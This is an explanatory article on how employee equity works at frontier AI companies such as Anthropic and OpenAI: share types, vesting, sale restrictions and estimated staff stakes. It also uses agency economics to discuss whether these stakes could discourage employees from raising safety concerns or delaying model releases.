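# Employee equity at frontier AI companies and its effect on safety and release decisions

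## How employee shares work at an AI company

Employee equity is pay in the form of company shares, or rights that can turn into shares, on top of a salary. Technology start-ups have paid people this way for decades, and the companies that build the most capable AI models do the same. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Staff outside research can get equity too. In 2024 Anthropic advertised a job managing calendars and expense claims, with equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*.

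Some of the people who test a new model, write up its risks and argue over whether it is safe to release also own part of the company that hopes to sell it. A release may raise the value of their shares, and a delay may lower it. The terms of a share grant don't show whether this makes employees less willing to raise a concern or hold a release back. But they do determine how much money an employee has at risk, for how long, and which parts of it the employer can take away or tie up.

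### Options, RSUs and profit units

Anthropic staff may hold stock options, restricted stock units, ordinary shares or a mix of these, according to *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a guide from Aspiriant, a wealth-management firm that advises the company's employees.

A stock option is the right to buy a share at an exercise price, which the company fixes when it grants the option. If the share is later worth more, the holder can buy it at the exercise price and keep the difference. US tax rules penalise options with an exercise price below the share's fair value on the day of the grant, so companies generally set it at that value, and people who join early get a very low price. The Business Times reported that Anthropic's outstanding options had an average exercise price of 52 cents at the end of 2023. The average was $1.30 for options granted in 2024 and $2.91 for all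 options outstanding on 30 September 2026. Seven weeks after that date, the company sold shares to the public at $83.

A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. The employee pays nothing for it, so an RSU keeps some value as long as the share does. The usual condition is time in the job, but Anthropic's RSUs also required the company to go public. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes both conditions and gives a service period of four years for most awards. Before the listing, an employee could have worked the full service period and still owned no shares from the award.

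Until its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI gave staff profit participation units (PPUs) instead of the usual RSUs and options, as Sherwood News reported. Its business was a for-profit company controlled by a nonprofit. Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, describe PPUs as essentially rights to the company's future profits. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees had first claim on profits, up to a cap of 100 times, and the nonprofit was to get what remained after everyone had reached their caps. Holders paid no exercise price, but they also had no ordinary shares to sell on a stock exchange, which is why Sacra thought organised sales to investors mattered more to OpenAI staff than the prospect of a listing.

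### Vesting

Whatever form the equity takes, it vests, meaning that the employee comes to own it gradually, and employees who leave normally lose whatever has not vested. A common start-up schedule runs for four years with a one-year vesting cliff, an initial period in which nothing vests. Under this schedule, an employee granted 10,000 options gets none if they leave after eleven months. On the first anniversary, 2,500 options vest at once, and about 208 more vest each month after that. An employee who leaves after two years keeps 5,000.

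OpenAI abolished its one-year vesting cliff in late 2025, so new staff earn equity from their first day. Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, interpreted the change as a way to compete for engineers. It also means that a new hire who leaves after a dispute in month ten keeps the equity that has already vested. Vesting in later years appears unchanged, however, and employers often add new grants to old ones, so long-serving staff tend to have some unvested equity at any time.

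### Shares of what?

People often describe a stake as a percentage of the company, but the percentage depends on which shares are counted. *Anthropic IPO*, Bercea's guide for the comparison site Financer, gives two counts from the final prospectus. About 13.22 billion Anthropic shares were to exist after the offering. The fully diluted count, which treats options, RSUs and other commitments as if they were already shares, is about 18.14 billion. At $83 a share, the company is worth about $1.10 trillion by the first count and about $1.5 trillion by the second. A person with 132,200 shares owns 0.001% of the company by the first count and about 0.0007% by the second. Multiplying the number of shares by the price is a safer way to measure what someone has at stake.

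An employee's percentage also shrinks over time, because a company that raises money usually issues new shares to the investors. This shrinking is called dilution. In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. The investors got about 6.7% of the company, and everyone else's percentage shrank by the same proportion. An employee with 0.001% before the round had 0.00093% after it. The stake was worth about $9 million both before (0.001% of $900 billion) and after, because the company now had $65 billion more in cash. Dilution at a fair price doesn't by itself reduce the value of existing stakes, and a round at a higher price per share than the last one increases their value on paper.

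Dilution matters especially at AI companies because they raise so much money. An employee's percentage may fall with each funding round while the dollar value of the stake rises, as long as investors keep paying more per share.

### From grant to cash

Take a grant of 10,000 Anthropic options with the average exercise price of $2.91, and suppose that all of them had vested by April 2026. To turn them into shares the holder has to exercise them, which costs $29,100. That is the small part of the bill. With the ordinary kind of option, the US tax authorities treat the gap between the share's value and the exercise price as wages in the year of exercise, even if the holder has sold nothing. (A second kind, the incentive stock option, gets gentler treatment but can still trigger a separate minimum tax.)

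Anthropic completed a tender offer that April at $25.91 a share, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports. If the tax authorities had accepted that price as the shares' value, exercising would have created about $230,000 of taxable income. At an illustrative combined tax rate of 40%, the holder would have owed $92,000 in tax and needed about $121,000 in cash, including the exercise price, to own shares that they might not have been able to sell.

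Many people therefore wait to exercise their options, which ties them to their employer. At many start-ups, people who leave have only about 90 days to exercise vested options before they lapse, and those without the cash may have to give them up.

RSUs have no exercise cost, but holders usually owe tax when the shares arrive. According to Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), holders of that company's newer RSUs should expect to owe ordinary income tax at a listing or similar event, and often to have some shares sold automatically to cover it. At the same 40% rate, someone with 10,000 RSUs at $83 would lose about 4,000 shares to tax and keep 6,000. Proceeds from the older PPUs were typically taxed as capital gains when the holder sold, which for many people means a lower rate.

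### Selling before a listing

Shares in a private company are hard to sell, even when many people want them, because they do not trade on an exchange, securities law restricts resale, and company agreements commonly forbid transfers without the company's consent. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list its shares publicly, that its ordinary shares had never had a public market. The company also barred special purpose vehicles, which pool outside investors' money to buy into a private company, from acquiring its stock, and warned the public to assume that any offer of pre-listing shares was invalid.

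The remaining way for staff to sell shares is a tender offer, in which they may sell some of their shares at a set price. The employer arranges the sale and can decide when it happens, who may take part and how much each person may sell. The buyer may be an outside investor or the company itself. In OpenAI's tender of late 2024, only people who had held their units for more than two years could sell them to the Japanese investor SoftBank, Fortune (2024) reported. Anthropic's 2025 buyback was open to current and former staff with at least two years at the company, who could sell up to a fifth of their holdings and no more than $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

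Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*, an analysis from a marketplace for private-company shares, argues that repeated tenders are becoming part of the vesting schedule and that companies design them to keep the employees rivals most want to hire. Augment has a commercial interest in the subject, but a two-year minimum does reward staying, whether or not that is its purpose. Employers also keep power over equity after it vests, because a former employee of a private company can own shares worth millions on paper and still depend on the company for an invitation to sell them. The exit agreements that caused a revolt at OpenAI in 2024 relied on this power.

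### What a fall in the share price costs

Once a company is listed, its shares have a public price, so employees can work out how much they would lose in a bad week. In the earlier example of 10,000 options at $2.91, each option is worth $80.09 when exercised at the offer price of $83. The grant is therefore worth $800,900 before tax, which accountants call its intrinsic value. If the share price falls by 30%, to $58.10, the grant is worth $551,900, a loss of $249,000, or 31%.

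Ten thousand ordinary shares would have lost the same $249,000, which is 30% of their value. Options like these behave almost exactly like shares, because the exercise price is so small beside the share price. In general, for an option worth exercising, the percentage change in intrinsic value is the percentage change in the share price multiplied by

S / (S − K)

where S is the share price before the change and K is the exercise price. (The formula holds as long as the share price stays above K.) With K at $2.91 the multiplier is 1.04. With K at 52 cents it is 1.006.

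If the exercise price is instead $80, the multiplier is nearly 28, and a 3.6% fall in the share price brings the intrinsic value to zero.

| Holding of 10,000 | Share price $58.10 (down 30%) | Share price $83 | Share price $107.90 (up 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, or vested RSUs | $581,000 | $830,000 | $1,079,000 |
| Options at $2.91 | $551,900 | $800,900 | $1,049,900 |
| Options at $80 | $0 | $30,000 | $279,000 |

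The $80 options are worthless to anyone who exercises them after the fall. They still have some value to a holder who can wait, because the price may recover before they expire, but someone with 90 days to exercise after leaving has much less time for that. In the bottom row, a 30% rise from $83 brings the holder $249,000 and a 30% fall costs only $30,000, so someone with a stake like this has a financial reason to favour a gamble. A holder of the $2.91 options would gain as much from a 30% rise as they would lose from a 30% fall.

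Nearly all of Anthropic's options fall into the second case. Their average exercise price is $2.91, so at most 3.6% of them could have had a price of $80 or more, even if all the others were priced at zero. RSUs also behave like shares. It is therefore reasonable to treat most employees' stakes as shares, which expose them to losses as well as gains.

A 30% swing is plausible for a company of this kind. Bercea notes that the first trade in Anthropic's shares, on 19 November 2026, was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. That increase added $285,000 to the value of the example grant.

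Leaving can cost an employee more than a fall in the share price. If only half of the 10,000 options have vested, an employee who resigns or loses the job when the share price is $83 forfeits the 5,000 unvested options, worth $400,450. The share price would have to fall by about half for the whole grant to lose that much value.

### Lock-ups, trading plans and inside information

Even after a listing, staff can't sell all their shares at once. Under a lock-up, insiders agree not to sell for a fixed period. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that this is meant to stop a rush of sales from pushing down the price of a new stock. The period can end in stages, and at Anthropic most staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day.

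The other restraint comes from the law on insider trading. In the United States an employee may not trade the company's shares on the basis of material non-public information, which roughly means facts that the public doesn't have and that a reasonable investor would consider important. At most companies the obvious examples are unpublished sales figures or a planned merger. At an AI company an unreleased model can qualify. Suppose an evaluator learns that the next flagship model has failed a safety test and will come out three months late. Investors who expect revenue from that model would want to know, and if the evaluator sells before the announcement, the sale may well be illegal. Job title makes no difference here. A junior tester who has read the results may know more that matters to the share price than the head of accounting does. (Plenty of test results are too minor to count, and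 the line isn't always clear.)

Public companies typically let most employees sell shares during trading windows after each earnings report, according to Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans*. This works fairly well when employees' main inside information is the quarter's sales, because the report makes it public. But an earnings report won't necessarily disclose what an AI lab's staff know about its next model.

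The alternative is a plan under Rule 10b5-1 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The employee commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of future sales while they have no inside information. The sales can then go ahead even if the employee later learns something important. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2022) explains that the SEC created the rule partly to give insiders an affirmative defence, which means that a person who can show they met its conditions is not liable, even if they had inside information on the day of the sale. The SEC later tightened those conditions in *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures*, which requires ordinary employees to wait 30 days between adopting a plan and the first sale. According to White & Case's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 10b5-1*, the wait gives insiders less chance to profit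 from whatever they knew when they signed.

Few companies impose such plans on their whole staff. Even for directors and top executives, only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage them as the only way to trade, according to *Anthropic被曝9月上市，还要限制员工出售股票* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. But Anthropic chose to require them for most employees. One person familiar with its thinking said the idea was linked to the company's wish to keep information flowing freely among staff after the listing. Chief executive Dario Amodei talks to employees at length twice a month and more openly than most heads of large companies, although Anthropic limits who sees certain key facts about its AI progress.

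Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* describes when Anthropic employees can sell their shares. After two early chances to sell, employees must set up plans for selling shares within a five-day window around each quarterly earnings report, and many must then wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum, before their first sale. Someone who misses one window may therefore wait close to three months for the next, and then two more months to sell.

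A safety evaluator who discovers a serious flaw can't sell their shares before the news breaks, which removes one bad incentive. But if the evaluator recommends a delay and the price drops as a result, they take the loss on every share not already sold under an earlier plan. Anyone who wants less money at stake when they judge a model has to arrange the sales months ahead, before the tests have shown anything.

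## How large staff stakes are at the main AI companies

Anthropic had to publish figures on its staff equity when it listed, so its figures are the most reliable. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know about its staff's holdings only from press reports and estimates. AI staff at SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta own shares in companies with many other businesses, so the value of a stake of the same size depends less on any one model.

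### Anthropic's $232 billion

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. The Business Times reported from the company's filing that its option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on that date, about $73 billion of it on vested options. Three months earlier the gains were $98.2 billion, with $50.1 billion on vested options, according to IBTimes UK. Gains on vested options grew by nearly half in one quarter because the shares rose in value and more options vested.

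These gains depend on the value Anthropic put on its shares at the time. A gain of $119 billion on 1.77 billion options is about $67 per option. Adding the average exercise price of $2.91 gives a share value of about $70. At the offer price of $83, the gain on the same options is about $142 billion.

The figure in most headlines is higher because it includes RSUs. CNBC put employee equity at about $232 billion, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) shows the calculation. The 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs total 2.8 billion shares. At $83 each, they are worth $232.5 billion, an average of nearly $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

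That sum ignores the cost of exercising the options, but this is only about $5 billion. A bigger problem is that it mixes equity people own with equity they have yet to earn. All 1.03 billion RSUs were still unvested on the day of the listing, because their holders had not completed the required service. About 61% of the option gains had vested by the end of September. If the same proportion holds at $83, the total breaks down roughly like this:

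- vested options: $87 billion
- unvested options: $55 billion
- unvested RSUs: $85 billion

So about $140 billion, or some 60% of the total, is unvested, and staff will get it only if they stay. The average employee has about $26 million unvested and $16 million vested.

The $232 billion also excludes ordinary shares that staff already own from exercising options. Under the lock-up terms, directors, officers, consultants and current and former employees, excluding the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, puts this at up to 315 million shares. If that is a tenth of the group's holdings, the total is at least 3.15 billion shares, or about $261 billion at the offer price. Some of the extra belongs to directors and consultants, so $232 billion is probably a modest underestimate of what current and former staff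 hold. Dividing it by the current headcount, however, tends to overstate the average stake of current staff, because former staff hold some of the equity.

The total also moves with the market. At the first trade on 19 November, the 2.8 billion shares were worth $312 billion. On 24 November the price touched $80.01, making the shares worth $224 billion. The average employee's holding lost almost $17 million in four trading days. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* linked the early part of the fall to worries about insider selling, during a wider slump in AI stocks. Swings this large could easily hide the effect of a short delay to one model, but they would be less likely to hide the effect of a long delay to a flagship.

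### With and without the founders

Counting Anthropic's seven founders, who are also employees, makes a large difference to the size of staff stakes. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) describes the $232 billion as excluding them, which is very nearly right. Their wealth is almost entirely in ordinary shares, which the sum leaves out, but it does include any options and RSUs they have received. Financial Express reported that chief executive Dario Amodei was granted 1,717,000 RSUs and 992,500 options in 2025, which together would be worth about $225 million at the offer price. Even if all seven founders had received as much, the total would be less than 1% of the $232 billion.

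The founders' own holdings are remarkably equal. Each had between 241 million and 245 million shares on 30 September, according to the figures that Financial Express took from the prospectus, and the seven together had 1.70 billion. At $83 this comes to $141 billion, or about $20 billion each. (These figures include some options and RSUs, so adding them to the staff total counts a few shares twice.)

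On the fully diluted count of 18.14 billion shares, the percentages are:

- staff options and RSUs alone: 2.80 billion shares, or 15.4% of the company
- with the founders' holdings added: 4.50 billion shares, or 24.8%

The 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the offering exclude options and RSUs, so dividing the staff's 2.8 billion by that number, to get 21%, would be a mistake. It is an easy one to make because the press valued the company using both this count and a larger one that includes options and RSUs. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gave a value of about $1.02 trillion at $78 a share, using outstanding shares only, while reports a week later gave $1.5 trillion at $83. The higher share price explains only about a seventh of that difference.

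The 15% figure is more useful for judging whether shares affect what ordinary staff say and do. The founders matter because they run the company, have a large say in when a model comes out, and each hold about 450 times as much as the average employee.

### What a typical employee holds

Anthropic discloses individual holdings only for its top executives and largest shareholders, so figures for other employees are outside estimates. Hill, a San Francisco marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96% of the staff, have more than $1 million in equity. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* also reports Hill's estimates that as many as 2,800 people have more than $10 million and about 600 have more than $100 million. It mentions seven billionaires too, who may be the seven founders. Investors who spoke to CNBC gave a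 slightly more cautious estimate of at least 400 early employees with more than $100 million.

If Hill is roughly right, just over half of the staff, or 2,800 people, have more than $10 million each. The median employee would then have a little more than $10 million, about a quarter of the $44 million average. About nine-tenths of the $232 billion would belong to those 2,800 people, because the 2,300 with between $1 million and $10 million can't have more than $23 billion between them.

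The size of an employee's stake depends mainly on when they joined. *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* (Weinberg) found that most of the wealth will go to the roughly 940 people who were at Anthropic by the end of 2024. Someone who received options on $1 million of stock that year would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vests. Seniority also matters. Chief financial officer Krishna Rao received 14 million options in 2024 with an exercise price of $1.30 each. At the offer price, they are worth $1.14 billion after the exercise cost. More than 8 million had not vested at the end of 2025.

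These stakes are much larger than salaries. A 1% move in the share price changes a $10 million stake by $100,000 and the average stake by about $440,000. The Business Times reported that an administrative job Anthropic advertised in 2024 paid between $140,000 and $190,000 a year.

Sacra estimates that about 2,800 current and former employees have stakes of $1 million or more, far fewer than Hill does. The match with Hill's figure of 2,800 people above $10 million is a coincidence. The two firms were measuring different things, and both had to guess at the size of awards, past sales and how many people had left. Reuters could not verify either result.

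Sacra counted only vested equity, before tax. More than 80% of Anthropic's staff joined after the end of 2024, so most people had vested only a small part of their awards, and many had vested nothing. Sacra also assumed a valuation of $1.35 trillion, about 10% below the value at the offer price, but that difference would only affect people close to the $1 million line. Sacra included former employees too, which should have raised its count. Vesting is therefore probably the main reason for the gap.

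The difference matters for anyone thinking of resigning over a safety dispute. Sacra's number is closer to how many people could leave tomorrow and still be millionaires, whereas Hill's includes people who will become millionaires only if they stay. Hill's method counts a new hire with $3 million in unvested RSUs as a millionaire, even though that person would forfeit all of them by leaving now.

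Anthropic seems to regard the money as a problem in hiring. Fore (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company was asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero, and that Dario Amodei had reportedly voiced concern about AI workers putting money ahead of the mission. The interview question is a weak test because candidates can guess the right answer.

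### What Anthropic staff have sold, and what they may sell

Before the listing, Anthropic treated any share sale without its board's approval as void, as Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) reported. The company bought back shares in 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion. The buyback totaled several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder, and no one could sell more than a fifth of their holdings. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, each received $1.15 million from the buyback as part of their reported pay for the year.

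In February 2026 outside investors lined up $5 billion to $6 billion for a much larger sale of Anthropic staff shares, at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. This time people needed only twelve months at the company to take part. When the tender offer closed in April, holders had sold about 180 million shares for $4.66 billion, so at least $340 million of the investors' money, and perhaps more than $1.3 billion, went unused.

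It isn't clear why staff didn't sell more. Some may have expected a higher price, and others may have wanted to avoid the tax or reached a personal limit on sales. Those who waited had large paper gains, because the offer price seven months later was more than three times the tender price. The shares sold in April would have sold for about $10 billion more at that price. Staff went into the listing with most of their equity unsold, and the April sale was equal to about 6% of the options and RSUs they still held in the autumn.

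Insiders usually have to wait three to six months after a listing before they can sell any shares. Anthropic's staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. At a steady share price, an employee with $10 million in vested shares could have sold $1 million on the first day and could sell another $3.5 million after the results. The other $5.5 million stays exposed to the share price for longer, and most staff will then have to sell under plans set up in advance.

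The founders face stricter terms. They must hold most of their shares until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or 365 days after the date of the prospectus, whichever comes first. According to Financial Express, they may transfer up to 29% earlier, from about the middle of May 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reported that each founder also planned to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering. For seven founders, that comes to 23.65 million shares, which matches the total that existing shareholders sold. At $83 a share, each founder would have received about $280 million for 1.4% of their stake.

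Other shareholders have their own release dates, so the supply of shares grows in steps. Up to 303 million shares become eligible for sale on 15 December, and up to about 3 billion after the results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. Many holders may not sell, but only about 6% of the company trades freely, so heavy selling could lower the price for employees who cannot yet sell.

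### OpenAI: 26% or 16%?

Press reports have put employee equity at OpenAI at 26% of the company, or $130 billion at the $500 billion valuation it reached in 2025. This figure combines about $80 billion in equity that staff already had with a $50 billion reserve for future grants, equal to 10% of the company. Reports differ on whether all of the $80 billion had vested or whether OpenAI had only granted it.

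OpenAI's 26% includes shares reserved for future grants, which nobody owns yet. The reserve shows how much OpenAI is prepared to pay in shares, but it gives no one a reason to keep quiet today, except perhaps people who hope for a large grant next year. Without it, staff equity is 16% of the company, almost the same as Anthropic's 15.4%, which also leaves out shares set aside for future grants. Comparing Anthropic's 15.4% with OpenAI's 26% would make OpenAI's staff look much more heavily invested than they probably are.

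In July 2026, the US property company Redfin (2026) estimated the value of staff stakes at both companies to work out how many homes employees could afford. For OpenAI, it used the 26% figure and a target valuation of around $1 trillion, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). That comes to $260 billion before tax, and Redfin put the after-tax amount at roughly $135 billion for current and former employees. At 16%, the stake would be worth $160 billion before tax. OpenAI has presumably granted part of the reserve since then, so the actual pre-tax value may be between $160 billion and $260 billion.

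Anthropic's prospectus shows that Redfin's estimate of the staff stake was too low. Redfin had assumed that staff held 10% to 15% of a company worth up to $1 trillion, which gave a midpoint of $120 billion. At the listing, the stake was worth $232 billion. Most of the difference came from the valuation, which rose by about half, and the rest from a staff share just above the top of Redfin's range. OpenAI's numbers have not yet been checked in this way.

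OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027, citing growing doubts about the safety of AI models among its reasons, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Anthropic überflügelt bei Börsengang SpaceX-Erlös* (2026). If safety really was a deciding factor, the company delayed a very large payday for its own staff because of it. But that is OpenAI's account, and it also had market reasons to wait. Gulf News noted that eight of the year's ten largest US listings were trading below their offer price by 18 November. OpenAI was reportedly aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). At that price, a 16% stake would be worth $200 billion and a 26% stake $325 billion.

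Meanwhile, OpenAI's staff have been able to sell some shares privately. The company's 2025 sale was larger than either of Anthropic's, at $6.6 billion.

OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of financial data the company showed investors (reprinted by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*). For a workforce of roughly 4,000, that comes to about $6 billion for the year. The average per employee was about 34 times that of 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, after adjusting for inflation. Stock pay was set to reach 46% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, compared with about 6% at those companies. OpenAI expected its annual stock pay to grow by about $3 billion each year until 2030.

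The $1.5 million is not comparable with Anthropic's $44 million, because the first is one year's pay and the second is everything the average employee has built up, at the current share price. A fairer comparison uses Anthropic's stock pay, which TechRadar put at about $1.1 billion in a recent quarter. That is about $208,000 per employee, or about $830,000 over a year. This figure is still too low because it leaves out RSUs. NDTV Profit explains that Anthropic recorded no expense for them before the listing, because they could not vest without one. It had $23.7 billion of RSU expense still to recognise after the listing, on top of $2.9 billion that it would have booked at once if the offering had closed at the end of June. Average stock pay at the two companies may well be similar, but their accounts don't yet show whether it is.

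The vesting cliff that OpenAI abolished in late 2025 was six months long, according to the Journal. Accounts that describe it as a year seem to reflect the usual start-up rule. If the Journal is right, the change helps only people who leave within their first six months.

### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. When SpaceX listed in June 2026, about 4,400 of its roughly 22,000 employees (20%) became millionaires, according to Mint's other *Anthropic IPO windfall* report. Hill's estimate for Anthropic is 96%. Many of the SpaceX millionaires had worked there for more than a decade, and most SpaceX staff build rockets and satellites.

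An xAI researcher who owns SpaceX shares therefore has money riding on launches and satellite internet as well as on Grok. Google DeepMind's staff hold shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising. Meta's AI researchers are in a similar position. A rough formula shows what this does to the link between a model and its makers' wealth:

change in wealth = stake × AI share of company value × percentage change in the value of the AI business

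At Anthropic or OpenAI the AI share is close to 100%. Suppose that a delayed model reduces the value of a company's AI business by 10%. An Anthropic employee with a $10 million stake loses $1 million. If AI models account for a fifth of Alphabet's value, a DeepMind employee with the same stake loses $200,000. (Both the 10% and the fifth are invented for the example.)

It is hard to estimate how much of Alphabet's business depends on AI. Google uses its Gemini models in its search engine, so a failed model could also damage the advertising business, and Alphabet's exposure to AI may be well above what it earns from selling AI directly. But Alphabet is also a major shareholder in Anthropic, so if a delay to Gemini sent customers to Claude, Alphabet's shareholders would recover a little of the lost money.

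A very large stake can also make up for AI being a small part of a company's value. The Journal reported that in 2025 Meta offered some researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. Even if AI models made up only a tenth of Meta's value, someone with $200 million in its shares would lose $2 million from the same 10% fall in the models' value, twice the loss of the Anthropic employee with $10 million. Working for a diversified company therefore weakens the link for most staff, but not necessarily for the few star researchers whose opinion of a model may matter most.

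Staff at companies that have been public for years can also get rid of their exposure more easily, because they can usually sell vested shares except during blackout periods around company results. Many Anthropic employees would need until well into 2027 to do the same, and OpenAI employees can't until the company arranges another sale.

### Anthropic and OpenAI side by side

Company-wide totals for SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta would mostly cover employees who don't work on AI. Of the two AI specialists, Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus and OpenAI's from press reports. OpenAI's value per employee is especially rough because former employees own part of the $80 billion.

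| | Staff share, fully diluted | Value | Headcount | Value per head | Rules on selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff options and RSUs | 15.4% | $232 billion at $83 a share | 5,300 | $44 million | 10% from the first day, 35% more after the 2026 results, then mostly under plans set up in advance |
| Anthropic, with the founders' holdings | 24.8% | $374 billion at $83 a share | 5,300 | $70 million | Founders must hold most of their shares for up to 365 days |
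| OpenAI, equity already granted | 16% | $80 billion at a $500 billion valuation | About 4,000 | $20 million | Only in sales that the company arranges |
| OpenAI, with the reserve for future grants | 26% | $130 billion at a $500 billion valuation | About 4,000 | Not meaningful, as nobody owns the reserve yet | No one can sell shares from the reserve |

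## How a stake could change what an employee does

Economists have long explained employee shares in terms of the agency relationship. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe this as a person or group (the principal) engaging someone else (the agent) to act for them and make some of the decisions. The agent has their own interests, so they won't always decide as the principal would want. In a company, the shareholders are the principals and the managers are the agents. Jensen and Meckling add that the same problem exists at every level of an organisation.

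Their main example is a manager who owns a whole company and then sells part of it. A sole owner bears the full cost of a nicer office. After selling 5%, the manager bears only 95 cents of each dollar spent, and so will spend a little more on the office. As the manager's percentage falls further, the manager is more tempted to spend this way and to avoid difficult work such as finding new ventures. Giving an agent shares has the opposite effect, because the agent then bears more of each dollar lost.

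Shares bring employees' interests closer to those of shareholders. At an AI company, the worry is that this may lead employees to care too much about the company's value, at the expense of people who own no shares and could be hurt by a bad model.

### Does a tiny percentage matter?

An employee with a $15 million stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion owns 0.001% of it. The employee bears one cent of every $1,000 the company loses, which seems like a weak motive.

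Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for groups that share the results of joint work. Each member bears the whole cost of their own effort and gets only part of what it produces, so each is tempted to free-ride on the others. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the proof for a team whose total output is visible but whose individual efforts are not. For a member to work as hard as is best for the team, their pay must rise by a full dollar with every extra dollar of output. But if the team divides all its output among its members, their raises can add up to only one dollar. A team of two or more can't satisfy both conditions. (This short version covers only smooth pay rules. Border's full proof covers the others too.)

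The team can get round the result if it is willing to let some money go to waste. It can pay each member a fixed bonus when output reaches a target and nothing when it falls short, so that anyone who slacks loses their own bonus along with everyone else's. Anthropic's RSUs worked a little like this while they still depended on a listing. Someone able to stop the listing would have risked their whole award by doing so, rather than a few per cent of it.

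For most staff, though, free-riding suggests that shares should barely affect conduct. Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, begin with a textbook formula for the share of a company that an employee should own if the only purpose is to motivate them:

b = v² / (v² + φcσ²)

Here v is how much the employee's effort adds to the company's value, φ is how much they dislike risk, c measures how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant, and σ² is the variance in the company's value due to causes outside their control. If the employee adds little and the share price swings a lot, b is close to zero.

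Oyer and Schaefer then fitted a more detailed model to the options companies gave middle managers. The compensation managers would need for bearing the risk was several orders of magnitude larger than what they would need for the extra effort. In an early draft, they found that the incentive effects below top management were trivial at any firm with about ten or more workers.

"Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?" (Oyer and Schaefer, 2005) concluded that companies grant options widely to keep people and attract optimists, rather than to motivate employees. A somewhat risk-averse employee who expects the stock to rise by about 25% a year would prefer the typical mix of salary and options to a cash salary that cost the employer the same.

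A company that pays in shares may attract people who are already optimistic, and so end up with few internal critics even if the shares never change anyone's mind. If this selection is the only cause, staff with large grants should be more optimistic than other people when they join, and their views should not shift as the grants grow. A study that followed the same employees over several years could test this.

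Oyer and Schaefer allowed that options could still make sense as an incentive if an employee can do something that greatly affects the company's value, is easy for the employee, and is hard for the company to observe. They had productive work in mind, but keeping quiet about a worrying test result may fit the description better than most work does. It takes no effort, though it may trouble the employee's conscience. Nobody sees it, and occasionally it might bring a flagship model to market months earlier.

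Some evidence also counts against pure free-riding. *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance* (Hochberg and Lindsey, 2010) found that companies whose staff options carried stronger incentives later performed better. The effect was concentrated in companies with fewer employees and in those that granted options broadly. Hochberg and Lindsey think the result for broad grants fits theories in which co-workers cooperate and monitor each other. Free-riding is easy in a company the size of Anthropic, which has 5,300 employees, but the group that tests one model is much smaller.

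### Two ways to lose money by speaking up

A safety concern can cost an employee money through two channels. The price channel is the effect of a safety decision on the employee's wealth through the value of the company. The forfeiture channel is the effect of losing equity, or the chance to sell it, after speaking up, being dismissed or resigning. The expected losses are:

- price channel: stake × fall in the share price if there is a delay × increase in the chance of a delay
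- forfeiture channel: unvested equity × chance of losing the job

Suppose, for illustration, that an employee has $10 million of vested and $5 million of unvested equity, and that delaying a model would cut the share price by 2%. A delay would cost the employee 2% of $15 million, or $300,000. If speaking up makes a delay one percentage point more likely, it lowers the expected value of the employee's equity by $3,000.

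If speaking up also brings a 5% chance of losing the job, and with it the unvested $5 million, the expected loss from that risk is $250,000, about 83 times the earlier loss. The two losses would be equal if the chance of losing the job were only 0.06%, or about one in 1,700.

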